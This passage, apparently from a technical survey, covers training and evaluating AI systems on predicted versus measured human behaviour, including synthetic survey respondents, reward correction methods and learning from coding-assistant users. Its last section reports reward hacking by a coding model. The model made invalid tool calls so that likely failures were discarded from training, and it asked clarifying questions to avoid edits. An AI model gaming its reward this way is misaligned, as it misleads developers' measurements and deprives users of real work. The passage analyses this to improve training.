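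Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the same inequality to explain when synthetic training data help. An outside signal can give a model any information it contains that the model's own data lack, and they count a fixed teacher model as such a signal. A behaviour predictor also qualifies, because it passes on information from recordings that the trained model never received. The benefit ends once the signal comes from the model itself. Li, Sun and Deng repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, and it rejected more of the same answers in each round until it accepted almost none. Retraining a satisfaction predictor on its own guesses creates the same kind of closed loop.

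### Why a prediction can be the better target

The inequality compares predictions with all the recordings used to train the predictor. In practice, the alternative to a prediction is often a single new measurement, which is noisy.

Suppose readers spend an average of 200 milliseconds on a word, with a standard deviation of 100 between readers. Using one reader's time to estimate the average gives a mean squared error of 100² = 10,000. If a predictor of the average has a systematic error of 15 milliseconds and a random error with a standard deviation of 30, its mean squared error is 15² + 30² = 1,125, about a ninth as large. A developer would have to average nine readers' times to do as well.

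The advantage shrinks if the model is trained on many similar texts, because averaging removes random errors but not the systematic one. The table gives the mean squared error of the average over n texts that share a systematic error and each have a different reader.

| Texts averaged | One reading per text | One prediction per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 315 |
| 40 | 250 | 248 |
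| 1,000 | 10 | 226 |

With these invented figures, predictions are the better target up to about 40 texts, and single noisy readings are better beyond that. Predictions therefore help most when measurements are scarce, which is also when developers are least able to check them.

A survey experiment by Suchecki and Florès (2026), *Answering the persona, not the person*, shows both the benefit of averaging and its limit. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants to a language model by attributes such as country and personal values, and the model answered 15 attitude questions in that person's place. They also estimated the average answer among real people with each profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated with this average at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. One synthetic answer was therefore a better guide than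 one real answer to what people with a given profile typically think.

The synthetic answers predicted the particular person's answers poorly, with correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The information argument implies correlations of about this size. If a synthetic answer correlates with a person's answer only through the average for the profile, that correlation should equal the synthetic answer's correlation with the average multiplied by the average's correlation with the person's answer. This gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini.

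Predictions can also help by putting existing information into a form that a model can use. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original text but teaches nothing to a reader who can't break the code. The paper defines a measure of information that depends on what the learner can compute, and by that measure, decrypting the message creates information. Predicted gaze may help reward models in the same way.

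*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that computation can create new structure to learn from. Its examples include AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. But unlike good moves in a game, which follow from the rules, people's responses to a text are not determined by the text alone. Computing on the text can make its properties easier to use, but word frequencies do that as well as predicted gaze does. An improvement in the trained model is therefore weak evidence that the signal contained any human information.

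### What predictions leave out

A predictor that minimises squared error outputs an average, and very different sets of ratings can have the same average. If everyone rates one reply 3 out of 5, while half of users rate another reply 1 and the other half rate it 5, the best prediction is 3 for both. A model trained on these predictions cannot distinguish a dull reply from a divisive one. Rare responses also barely change the average. If one user in a hundred is upset by a joke and rates it 1, and everyone else rates it 5, the average is 4.96.

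Predictions also lack any information missing from the predictor's inputs. For example, the synthetic gaze that failed on rereading came from a predictor that never received the question being answered.

A predictor can output a range of responses instead of an average, but the range has to be realistic. When Suchecki and Florès had the models answer repeatedly as the same person, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile. Across the 15 questions, synthetic answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which describes a method for generating whole sets of survey answers, warns that such answers may distort minority views.

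The synthetic answers varied less within groups than the real answers did, but differed more between groups. A person's profile explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. In the synthetic answers, the profile produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) found the same exaggeration with four models on two other surveys, for nearly every combination of question and demographic group.

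*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 language models as survey respondents, shows what can happen to a model trained on such data. For each language model, the researchers fitted a regression to its synthetic respondents, predicting a performance score from attitude and engagement scores, and then tested the regression on real people. For 20 of the 37 models, R² was negative, so the regression did worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

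### What pretraining fills in

The models that Suchecki and Florès tested received each person's profile but none of that person's answers to the 15 questions, so the exaggerated differences must come from the models' earlier training. Pretraining text, C, is a second source of information about people, and the limit on what the trained model can learn about them becomes

I(h; M) ≤ I(h; D) + I(h; C | D)

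The added term can be large, because people wrote the text. Suchecki and Florès cite a study in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. They also cite a comparison across 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which synthetic answers ranked the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people would have.

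Text mostly records what people have written about voters, shoppers or readers, which can differ from how those groups behave. In the synthetic answers, the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in people's. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute, the models relied most on the next one for 13 of the 15 questions, even though the people described had not changed.

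Fine-tuning on human recordings reduces this problem only for inputs similar to those recorded. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the reading times of newspaper readers, then uses it to predict reading times for a legal contract. Fine-tuning taught the model to convert its internal representation of a text into reading times, but the representation of the contract came from pretraining. The predictions may be good, but no recording of anyone reading a contract contributed to them, and they look no different from predictions that recordings support.

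### Tests for human content

Several comparisons can show whether a signal depends on the people recorded.

| Test | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Replace the predictions with simple features, such as word length and frequency | If the trained model does equally well, it did not need the human recordings |
| Shuffle the human values between items, or remove them, and keep the same loss | If the gain remains, it comes from the extra loss or network |
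| Use measured and predicted values on the same items | If only measured values help, the predictor has lost the useful part |
| Retrain the predictor on a different group of people | If its predictions hardly change although the groups behave differently, they reflect its assumptions or inputs |
| Compare its accuracy with how well people predict one another | A large shortfall means that it misses something people share |

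If two people's responses to the same items have a correlation of r, and people differ only by independent noise, then even the true average has a correlation of only √r with one person's responses. With r = 0.25, no predictor working from the text could achieve a correlation above 0.5 with a single reader's responses. Reaching this ceiling doesn't prove that the predictor learned from people, because word length alone might reach it.

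In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), Sarch, Campbell and colleagues ran several of these tests in one experiment, using measured gaze. They recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. A large model then wrote reasoning for each problem, linking each step to a point in the image, and a smaller model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate that reasoning. The gaze match in the table measures, in bits per fixation, how much better the smaller model's points predict where people looked than a uniform guess does.

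| Reasoning written with | Accuracy | Gaze match |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between problems | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Every fixation, from the right problem | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| People compared with one another | – | 1.97 |

When the model used every fixation, accuracy with correct gaze and with shuffled gaze differed by only 0.1 points. Correct gaze taught the model to look where people look, but this did not help it answer. The gap of more than nine points between the optional guide and shuffled gaze does not measure the value of correct gaze, because the shuffled version used every fixation. Gaze as an optional guide added 1.1 points, but that gain vanished after reinforcement learning on correct answers, when the versions with and without gaze both reached 68.8%. The gaze match remained somewhat higher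 with gaze, at 1.15 compared with 0.99. Even without gaze data, the model came to choose points that people look at, because they are useful for solving the problems.

The same tests give mixed results for predicted behaviour. In the reading studies, simple features did about as well as the predictions. Word frequency could replace predicted reading times in training, and word length and familiarity accounted for the whole effect of gaze guidance on native readers. Säuberli and colleagues trained their predictor on native speakers, yet its predictions correlated slightly better with non-native readers' times than with native readers'. The predictor had probably learned little specific to native speakers. Retraining it on learners would show whether the training group matters.

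Replacing measured gaze with synthetic gaze weakened its link with people's preferences, and synthetic gaze added nothing in the grammar experiment. The gains in reward models are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 5.6 points by spreading predicted reading times over neighbouring words and placing the resulting gaze vectors before the text. Adding the gaze vectors to the word vectors instead raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The human information was the same in both cases, so much of the larger gain must depend on how the values enter the network. Training on shuffled reading times would show how much of the rest depends on gaze.

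The evidence that a predicted signal carries human information is stronger for clicks. In Alibaba's experiment with product titles, models ranked titles more accurately when they were trained on products with more views. Fewer views make the labels noisier, which has an effect similar to shuffling some of them, so the models must have learned something from what shoppers clicked on. Meta's advertising test would have needed a version trained on shuffled clicks to show this.

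### Centaur and the question of shortcuts

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and the debate over it is about whether such a model learns behaviour or shortcuts. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and chosen so far.

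Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on participants held out of training was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person actually made. Centaur and Llama share the same pretraining, so Centaur's improvement over Llama came from fine-tuning on human choices. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in some experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

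In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When only the list of past choices remained, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. However, on all four tasks it did better with the full text than with any altered version. An outside researcher quoted by Live Science thought the result shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

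A tendency to repeat choices is human behaviour, so these patterns carry some human information. But a predictor relying on them would not capture how people respond to the content of a task, which a developer needs to know when the content is new.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, provide the best evidence that such models do use the content. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing more of the text at each step. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

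retention = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of possible choices and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly. Without instructions, retention was 0.84. Also replacing the details of what participants saw and were told with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" lowered it to −0.12. With only minimal instructions and past choices, it was −0.26. Past choices alone were not enough on average, although they had been enough on some tasks in earlier studies.

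The negative values should be read with some caution. A model that only lacked information could score zero by giving every outcome the same probability, so these models gave too much probability to wrong outcomes, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. Retraining them on the altered text would show how much they can predict without the content.

Oh and Gobet also found that the benefit of human data was mostly limited to familiar experiments. On held-out participants in Psych-101, all 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion parameters. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, only three of them did, though most of the fine-tuned models were smaller than the model they were compared with.

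Another objection is that Centaur may not behave like a person when it isn't given a person's past choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice. If a participant makes 100 choices and switches once, this model is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch if it made its own choices. In the paper's simulations, Centaur chose between two options, one of which paid off more often until the odds reversed halfway through. In some runs, it never adapted. Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur in this task but adapted more like a person when it made its own choices.

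In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's own choices did not show this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned similar rewards. The two teams used different measures, and a simulation can match people's average score without reproducing the pattern the experiment was designed to detect.

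A participant's past choices are measured behaviour. When Centaur receives them, its input x contains information about that particular person, which can make its predictions more accurate. A predictor that scores a newly written reply may have some of the user's history, but it has no record of the user's reaction to that reply. Accuracy at predicting the next choice from a long record of earlier ones can therefore overstate how well a predictor would work as a reward.

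## Checking and correcting predictions with new measurements

Developers can show a system's outputs to some people, record their reactions, and then train on those reactions directly or use them to correct the predictions.

### Predicted and measured rewards at Kuaishou

In August 2025, Kuaishou compared the two kinds of reward on its two video apps. Its recommendation system, OneRec, works like a language model. It processes a user's viewing history and generates a short code that identifies the next video.

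The first version of OneRec learned only from a reward model because there was no large record of how people reacted to OneRec's own choices. Kuaishou's older recommendation system still chose almost all the videos people saw. A reward model could score OneRec's choices without anyone having to see them. But OneRec had to generate extra recommendations for the reward model to score, and Kuaishou had the computing power to do this for only 1% of users.

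By its second version, OneRec served a quarter of all traffic, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes a reward based on how long people actually watched. Long videos collect more watch time whether or not people like them, so the reward compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter count as +1, viewings of videos the user marked as disliked count as −1, and training ignores the rest.

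Kuaishou then ran an A/B test of three versions, one trained on the reward model, one on measured feedback, and one on both. The table shows changes relative to the first OneRec. All three also had a new architecture, so the useful comparison is between the columns.

| App and measure | Reward model | Measured feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
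| Kuaishou, watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou, likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Kuaishou, comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite, time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite, watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Kuaishou Lite, likes | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Kuaishou Lite, comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

Measured feedback did slightly better on time in app, which Kuaishou considers the most important measure. The difference was 0.03 percentage points in one app and 0.05 in the other, and Kuaishou gives no margins of error. On watch time, measured feedback did better in the main app and worse in Kuaishou Lite. The reward model led to far more likes and comments, probably because its score combined several goals, while the measured reward came mainly from watch time. The test therefore compared two goals as well as two sources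 of reward. Separating their effects would require a reward model that predicts the same watch-time score.

Another of Kuaishou's experiments shows more clearly why it matters which system's recommendations people were reacting to. It compared two versions trained on about the same amount of measured feedback. One learned only from reactions to the older system's recommendations, and in the main app its users watched 0.9% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments than users of the first OneRec. The other also learned from reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, and its users watched 0.7% more videos and wrote 6.4% more comments, although their total watch time rose less. Measured feedback can therefore also suffer from distribution shift if it comes from reactions to another system's outputs.

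The version Kuaishou released used only measured feedback, which kept the system simpler. Researchers without live users still depend on predictions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several members of the OneRec team, used public datasets and rewards from a fixed teacher model in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. They acknowledged that such rewards are imperfect.

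### Correcting an average

Most developers can't measure every case, but they can often measure a few hundred. Suppose a company has predicted user satisfaction for 100,000 chatbot conversations, and the average prediction is 0.72. It picks 500 conversations at random and finds out whether those users were satisfied. The average prediction for these 500 is 0.70, but only 61% of the users were satisfied. The average residual (the measurement minus the prediction) is −0.09, so the corrected estimate for all conversations is 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63. In general,

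corrected average = average of f(x) over all N cases + average of (H − f(x)) over the n measured cases

The estimate is slightly higher than the 0.61 observed in the sample. The predictor rated the 500 conversations 0.02 lower than conversations in general, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average by chance, and the correction adds that 0.02 back.

The standard error is

√( Var(H − f)/n + Var(f)/N )

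If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40 and the predictions one of 0.28, the standard error is 0.018 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.63 ± 0.035. The 500 answers alone would give 0.61 ± 0.043, and the company would need about 740 answers to match the corrected estimate's precision. The uncorrected average of 0.72 has a standard error below 0.001, so it looks far more precise than either estimate, but it is probably about 0.09 too high.

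Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the predictor is, as long as the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same population and the predictor did not learn from the measurements used to correct it. A predictor fitted to the 500 answers would have unusually small errors on them, so the correction would be too small. If a company has no other measurements to train on, it can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which divides the measured cases into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

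Sometimes a company is more likely to measure certain cases than others. Let p(x) be the probability of measuring case x, and let A be 1 if the company measured it and 0 if not. The corrected average is then the average over all cases of

f(x) + (A/p(x)) · (H − f(x))

The factor 1/p(x) is the same kind of weight that Christakopoulou and colleagues gave to survey answers at Google. This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The company knows the probabilities if it picks cases at random and measures every case it picks, but it has to estimate them if the survey is voluntary.

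A poor predictor can make the estimate less precise than the measurements alone. If the predictions in the example were unrelated to satisfaction, the standard error would be 0.025, compared with 0.022 for the 500 answers alone. To address this, *PPI++* (2023) gives the predictions an adjustable weight λ, so the estimate becomes 0.61 + λ · (0.72 − 0.70). A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that extra predictions can still hurt, because the best weight also has to be estimated, and a few measurements may not be enough to estimate it well.

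The correction also fixes only the average. A mean residual of −0.09 could arise because every prediction is 0.09 too high, or because half are correct and half are 0.18 too high. Subtracting 0.09 from every score would not change their ranking, so a model rewarded with the corrected scores would learn to write the same replies as before.

### Correcting the training signal

A correction changes what a model learns only if it enters the training updates. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters reduces its loss. The developer first computes the gradient from predicted labels on all cases. On the measured cases, the developer computes it from both human and predicted labels, then adds the average difference, human minus predicted, to the first gradient. The resulting gradient is correct on average even if the predictor is biased. *ABC-Align* (Frankel,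 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind: PP-SSL, from 2025, which adjusts the weight λ during training, and PPI-SVRG, from 2026, which adds another technique for reducing noise.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, worked out what such a correction does to individual labels. Every unmeasured case keeps its predicted label, even if it is wrong. A measured case gets the label

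f(x) + k · (H − f(x))

where k is the total number of cases divided by the number measured. In their training batches, half the cases had human labels, so k was 2. If the predictor gives one image a 0.7 chance of being preferred and a person prefers the other, the label becomes 0.7 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.7. This is impossible as a probability, but it makes up for similar errors on cases that nobody checked. An unmeasured case benefits only indirectly, because what the model learns from measured cases also affects its output on similar ones.

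Pham and colleagues tested the method on image generators. People had compared 1,250 pairs of images, and a vision-language model predicted preferences for another 3,750. In a blind test with about 20 raters, images from the generator trained with the correction won 54.1% of comparisons, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 57.7%), against images from a generator trained as if both kinds of label were equally reliable. The improvement is therefore probably real but small. A generator trained on human labels for all 5,000 pairs beat the corrected one by about the same margin. The correction helped least when the predicted labels came from the image generator itself, which had already learned from the human labels used to correct them.

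Adding predictions can't remove all the noise. Frankel and colleagues show that if the correction has to be right on average, the remaining noise in each update is at least S/n, where n is the number of human labels and S depends on how closely the predicted-label gradients follow the human-label ones. A million more predictions leave this minimum unchanged. Their own method accepts some bias in return for less noise, by giving the human correction a weight of

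a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the predictor's bias. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.99 with 10,000. With few labels, the method tolerates some of the predictor's bias because the correction would be so noisy.

A reward model trained on a dataset in which 1% of the pairs had human labels and the rest had simulated predictions, wrong 20% of the time, reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the human labels alone. But the simulated predictions came from flipping human labels at random, whereas real predictors make systematic errors. In another test, smaller reward models supplied the predicted labels, and the method beat the next-best one by 3 to 7 percentage points. It also raised accuracy from 66% to 71% with labels from an untrained model that agreed with people only half the time. Such labels contain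 almost no information about preferences, so at least some of the method's advantage must come from something else, such as steadier training.

None of these methods covers replies that only the retrained chatbot writes, for which the density ratio is infinite. The company has to measure people's responses to the new version, as Säuberli and colleagues did with their generated stories. With 500 new answers per version and the same standard deviations as before, the difference in satisfaction between two versions has a standard error of about 0.025. A fall of less than about five percentage points could therefore be due to chance.

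### Asking people only when the predictor is unsure

If questions annoy users, a developer may prefer to ask only when the answer would help most. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did this with a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. Each paid caller had a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and its phone number.

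A predictor estimated whether each call had succeeded. If it put the probability of success between 15% and 85%, the service asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" It used the answer as the reward and added it to the predictor's training data. Otherwise it used the prediction as the reward. At the start the service asked almost every caller, and the range narrowed to 15–85% after 50 calls.

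The predictor was a Gaussian process, which estimates both an underlying score μ and the variance σ² of that estimate. The probability of success is

Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A call with a score of 1.5 and a variance of 0.2 has a 91% probability of success, so the service doesn't ask. If the call is unlike earlier ones and the variance is 3, the same score gives 77%, and it does.

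Over three training runs totalling 2,550 calls, the service asked for 454 ratings and relied on predictions for the other 2,096 calls. Later in training, callers rated 90.9% of its calls successful, compared with 87.1% for a version that asked every caller and trained on every answer. Su and colleagues think that asking less worked better because callers often rated carelessly or forgot part of their task. Their predictor allowed for errors in the ratings, whereas the other version treated every answer as correct.

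The predictor was much worse at recognising failures than successes. Of the 2,096 calls it judged without asking, 204 had failed according to the callers, and it identified only 52% of these. It treated the other 98 or so as successes, so training rewarded whatever the service had done in those calls. Because the predictor was confident about them, the service never asked the questions that would have exposed the errors.

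If the service had also asked about a random 5% of the calls it was confident about, it would have asked some 105 more questions and found about five of the hidden failures. Counting each one 20 times would give an estimate of about 100 hidden failures. This is the doubly robust formula, with a high p(x) where the predictor is unsure and a low one elsewhere. In 2024, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues proposed this combination for research that uses language models to annotate text. People label mainly the texts on which the model is unsure, and the weights keep the final estimates unbiased.

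### When predictions can rank two systems

A developer often only needs to know which of two systems people would respond to better. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare treatments. Waiting to see how many patients die can take years, so they often use a surrogate outcome that they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. But a surrogate can predict the real outcome well and still mislead researchers about a treatment's effect. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, yet in a large trial in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed those heartbeats increased deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

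In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome. In economics, Susan Athey and colleagues combined many early outcomes into a "surrogate index" that predicts a later outcome. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that Prentice's condition alone doesn't rule out the paradox. A prediction based on everything through which the treatment works has a stronger guarantee, because it also gives the size of the effect.

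For a behaviour predictor, the condition is that switching systems affects people's responses only through x, the input the predictor receives. If this holds and the predictor is right on average for both systems' outputs, then

E_new[H] − E_old[H] = E_new[f(x)] − E_old[f(x)]

and the predicted difference is the real one. The condition fails if, for example, the new chatbot takes twice as long to answer and the predictor receives only the text.

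The farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from predicted hearts show another way Prentice's condition can fail. Suppose that in the log, 0.2% of replies with a farewell got a heart and 0.1% of other replies did, entirely because farewells came at the end of good conversations. A predictor that learned only the link between farewells and hearts scores replies with a farewell at 0.2% and other replies at 0.1%. If a new version of the chatbot adds a farewell to every reply, its average score is 0.2%, but people still give hearts to about 0.1% of its replies because the conversations are no better. Replies with the same score then get hearts at different rates depending on which version wrote them, which the condition rules out.

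Residuals offer a direct check. If the company measures a random sample of responses to each version,

real difference = predicted difference + (average residual, new − average residual, old)

An error that affects both versions equally cancels out, so a biased predictor can still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the errors differ. Suppose the old version has a predicted satisfaction of 0.70 and an average residual (measured minus predicted) of −0.05, while the new one has 0.74 and −0.12. The corrected figures are 0.65 and 0.62, so the new version is worse despite its higher prediction. We would expect this pattern when a model has learned to exploit its predictor, because its residuals become more negative as its predicted scores rise.

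### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Developers don't need to predict behaviour if users react to nearly everything a model produces. Programming tools suit this approach well because programmers routinely accept or reject suggestions as they work.

In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

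0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. An alternative would be to train a second model to predict acceptance and use it to hide weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues believe that GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, had used such a filter in 2022. They preferred to train Tab itself not to produce those suggestions.

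The company's training method requires programmers' reactions to the current model's suggestions. After each update, the company had to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before updating it again, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from fewer unwanted interruptions.

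In March 2026, the company reported using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions to the current version, updates the model, runs it through standard tests and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. They say simulating a user is harder than simulating a computer, and learning from real users avoids the errors of a simulated one. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which a predictor given only the code would have missed.

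Smaller projects can use the same approach. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source coding assistant learns from whether the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds, without a reward model. The ten-second limit is a judgement about what the behaviour means, because a programmer who takes eleven seconds to read a good suggestion is counted as rejecting it.

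GitHub trains on predictions and uses measured behaviour to decide what to release. For Copilot's next-edit suggestions, a large reasoning model grades the trained model's output during reinforcement learning. GitHub then gives the most promising versions to a small share of users in an A/B test. In summer 2025, it tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the existing model. This procedure exposes users to fewer untested versions than Cursor's does, but the trained model can learn the grader's errors, and GitHub can use the A/B test only to reject a model that has done so.

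### Gaming measured behaviour

Measured behaviour has no prediction error, but a model can still learn to raise the reward without helping users. Composer, a model that calls tools to read files or run commands, did so in two ways, one of which involved invalid tool calls. Its developer at first discarded any example that contained one, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

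This resembles users not answering surveys, except that the model influenced which outcomes went missing. The remaining reactions were accurate but no longer representative of Composer's work.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible, but it never earned less reward than editing, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who complain or leave when they don't get their work done, than in a simulation, where cheating just produces a higher score. The company caught this problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which it wasn't training Composer to increase.

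A model can similarly raise its acceptance rate with little effort by making only safe suggestions. GitHub's November 2025 release had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than the version before it but showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions. They also hid suggestions 25.6% less often, so the change may have been worthwhile, but the acceptance rate alone would have made it look like an improvement with no downside.

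Some effects appear only in the combined behaviour of many users. When Kuaishou let OneRec-V2 handle every request from a test group, likes rose by 15% in the main app and 13% in Kuaishou Lite compared with the first OneRec. But views of videos with little or no viewing history fell by 45% and 37%. A reward based on how long each person watches has no term for whether new videos get watched. The drop also affects later training, because a video that few people see produces few reactions to learn from.
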